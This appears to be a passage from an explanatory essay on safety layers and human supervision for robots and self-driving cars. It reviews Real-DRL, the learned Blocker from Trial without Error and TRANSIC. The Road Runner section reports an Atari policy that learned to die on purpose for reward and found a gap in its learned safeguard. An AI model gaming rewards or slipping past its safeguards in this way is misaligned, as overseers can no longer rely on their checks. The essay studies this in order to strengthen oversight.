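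Mao and colleagues first tested Real-DRL on a real four-legged robot. They compared it with a policy that an earlier safe-learning method had trained in a simulator with random friction and delays. That policy broke the safety limits on the real robot, while Real-DRL stayed within them. After 20 runs of 15 seconds each, the student could stay safe without the teacher. The full system also handled kicks, pushes and a load of about four pounds dropped on the robot's back, none of which had occurred in the student's training.

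A harder test took place in simulation, on uneven ground with unexpected patches of ice. The robot had to pass four waypoints without falling or hitting anything.

| Design | Waypoints | Result | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe learning with a stability reward | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Safe learning with a physics model | 1 | Collided | – | – |
| Run-time assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – | – |
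| Teacher alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Two designs with conventional backups failed. This fits the braking example, in which a backup's fixed model can be inaccurate on ice. But the teacher, a physics-based controller, finished the course by itself, so the safety seems to have come mainly from that controller. Learning made the robot 18% faster and cut its energy use by 19%.

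The table reports only one outcome for each design, and Mao and colleagues set up the rival methods themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often each would fail. Their claim that Real-DRL assures safety against "unknown unknowns" also goes too far, because their proof assumes that the difference between the model and reality stays below a known bound. An extra mechanism is meant to detect when the bound no longer holds and to compensate, but they acknowledge that real environments can break the assumption. The teacher also cannot protect against a hazard that nobody included in the safety limits. For example, it would keep the robot upright while the robot walked into a child, unless the limits covered children and the teacher had a way to detect them.

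### Teaching a machine to say no

Some limits are hard to write down but easy for a person to recognise. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether software could learn such limits by watching a human supervisor. They used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe.

A person watched a new policy learn to play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the policy was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the policy received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed. Without any oversight, the policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

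| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defences | None |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

In Pong, the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe by other policies, including one trained to seek catastrophes out. Policies that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. The Pong policy seemed to forget the penalty after avoiding catastrophes for a while, so the Blocker could never be removed.

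The game Road Runner showed the weakness of a learned safeguard. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and earn more points than on the second, so training rewarded dying. An early Blocker prevented most deaths until about 16 million frames into training. The policy then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen few examples like this and did not block it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been.

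If a policy keeps learning after release, the learning process acts as an unintended search for gaps in its safeguard. Freezing the policy before release prevents this search, but the safeguard can still encounter new situations.

### How much watching it takes

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour the method needs. The time C that a person spends watching is

C = t × ρ × N

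where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. That is cheap because a new policy attempts catastrophes constantly.

Once the policy had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with such a policy, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching, even for a very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

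This is a problem for simulation-trained policies, because engineers train them in simulation so that they make few dangerous mistakes in the real world. If a policy attempts one dangerous action every 100,000 hours, collecting 120 examples would take 12 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night would need about 16 months, and its supervisors would have to recognise every case. Saunders and colleagues suggest training a policy in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would produce examples faster but omit any catastrophes that the simulator doesn't model.

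They also chose only catastrophes that the policy could avoid at the last moment. A supervisor needs more skill when the decisive mistake comes long before the harm, as when a pilot flies into a valley too narrow to turn around in.

### Learning from corrections

A supervisor's corrections can also improve the policy itself. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used them to repair simulation-trained policies for a robot arm that assembles furniture.

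1. Engineers train a base policy in simulation.
2. The policy runs the real robot while a person watches. If it makes a mistake or gets stuck, the person takes over with a hand controller and corrects it.
3. A second network, the residual policy, learns the size and direction of each correction. If the person moved a joint from 30 to 34 degrees, it learns to add 4 degrees in similar situations. Another part of the network, the gate, learns when the person chose to intervene.
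4. The robot then works alone. The base policy acts by itself unless the gate predicts that a person would have stepped in, in which case the robot adds the learned correction.

The method keeps the base policy unchanged because retraining it directly on the corrections tends to erase what it learned in simulation. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,043 corrections over 227 runs. They then tested each method on the real robot, 20 times for each of four tasks.

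| Method | Steady the tabletop | Pick up a leg | Insert the leg | Screw it in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 10% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Simulation with randomisation | 35% | 60% | 15% | 35% | 36% |
| The same, retrained on human data | 55% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 39% |
| Imitation of people, no simulation | 40% | 25% | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| IWR, an earlier method that learns from interventions | 65% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
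| TRANSIC | 100% | 95% | 45% | 85% | 81% |

The gains over the other methods are large even with only 20 attempts per task, but the absolute success rates are much less certain. A robot that succeeds in all 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The robot also failed to insert the leg more than half the time, even though that task had received the most corrections.

Later corrections helped less than earlier ones. The average success rate was 34% with no corrections, 54% with a quarter of them, 65% with half, 76% with three quarters and 81% with all. Performance also held up when Jiang and colleagues deliberately widened the gap between simulation and reality, for example by fitting a shorter gripper or making the tabletop rougher. TRANSIC averaged 77% over five such changes, compared with 18% for IWR.

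The gate had learned part of the supervisor's job. With a person deciding when to apply the corrections, the robot succeeded 82% of the time, almost the same as with the gate. But a person had decided when to intervene in every recorded run, and the gate only had to recognise similar moments in the same few tasks.

In these tasks, the supervisor could also wait for the robot to make a mistake and then repair it, because the worst outcome was a dropped part or a bent gripper. In a car, the supervisor has to intervene before a mistake has its full effect, and nobody can collect hundreds of corrections for an event that happens once a year. The method seems best suited to frequent, recoverable errors. These make up a large part of the sim-to-real gap, but most of the danger comes from errors that are rare or can't be undone.

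### A division of work

These results support having machines enforce limits that engineers can state in advance and measure reliably, such as a minimum distance, a maximum force or the height of the ground. Machines are especially useful when a hazard develops within a few seconds. People would handle situations that no one described beforehand and decide whether the system should keep running. For example, a person would decide whether a fleet of cars should go out on an icy morning, and software would brake each car.

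Corrections can gradually shift work from the supervisor to the machine. The first time a robot jams a table leg, a person has to step in, but after enough similar cases the residual policy can handle the problem. Similarly, if supervisors report an unfamiliar hazard, the next release may include a written limit for it.

### The case against it

A safety layer can enforce a rule only if its sensors can detect when the rule applies, and they can't yet do this reliably for many rules about other people. The rule against passing a stopped school bus is easy to state, but in Austin both a Waymo car and its remote agent failed to recognise that it applied.

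Written rules can also be wrong for the situation, as Cruise's pull-over rule was. A car forbidden to cross a solid line might be unable to make way for an ambulance. Hobbs and colleagues list the ability to turn off run-time assurance among the things designers should consider. But people can also turn off a safeguard for a bad reason, as Uber did when it disabled Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving.

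Bainbridge's irony applies even more strongly here, because the supervisor would handle only the strangest cases. An automatic layer may also hide warning signs, because a policy that makes an error every hour appears to work well if the layer corrects each one. Supervisors would need to see when the layer intervenes and investigate unusual interventions. Otherwise, they may learn that the policy is poor only when the layer fails to correct an error.

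People also have a mixed record on the slower decisions that this division leaves to them. Cruise kept its fleet running for weeks after the dragging, and Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving while buses were loading. Both companies had time to think, but they stood to lose money and reputation by stopping, and faster reactions or better attention would not change that.

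Before release, a company could commit to suspending the service if unexplained activations of the safety layer reach a set threshold. The software can count these activations accurately and report the total to both the company and a regulator. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a company that sets its own has a reason to set it high.
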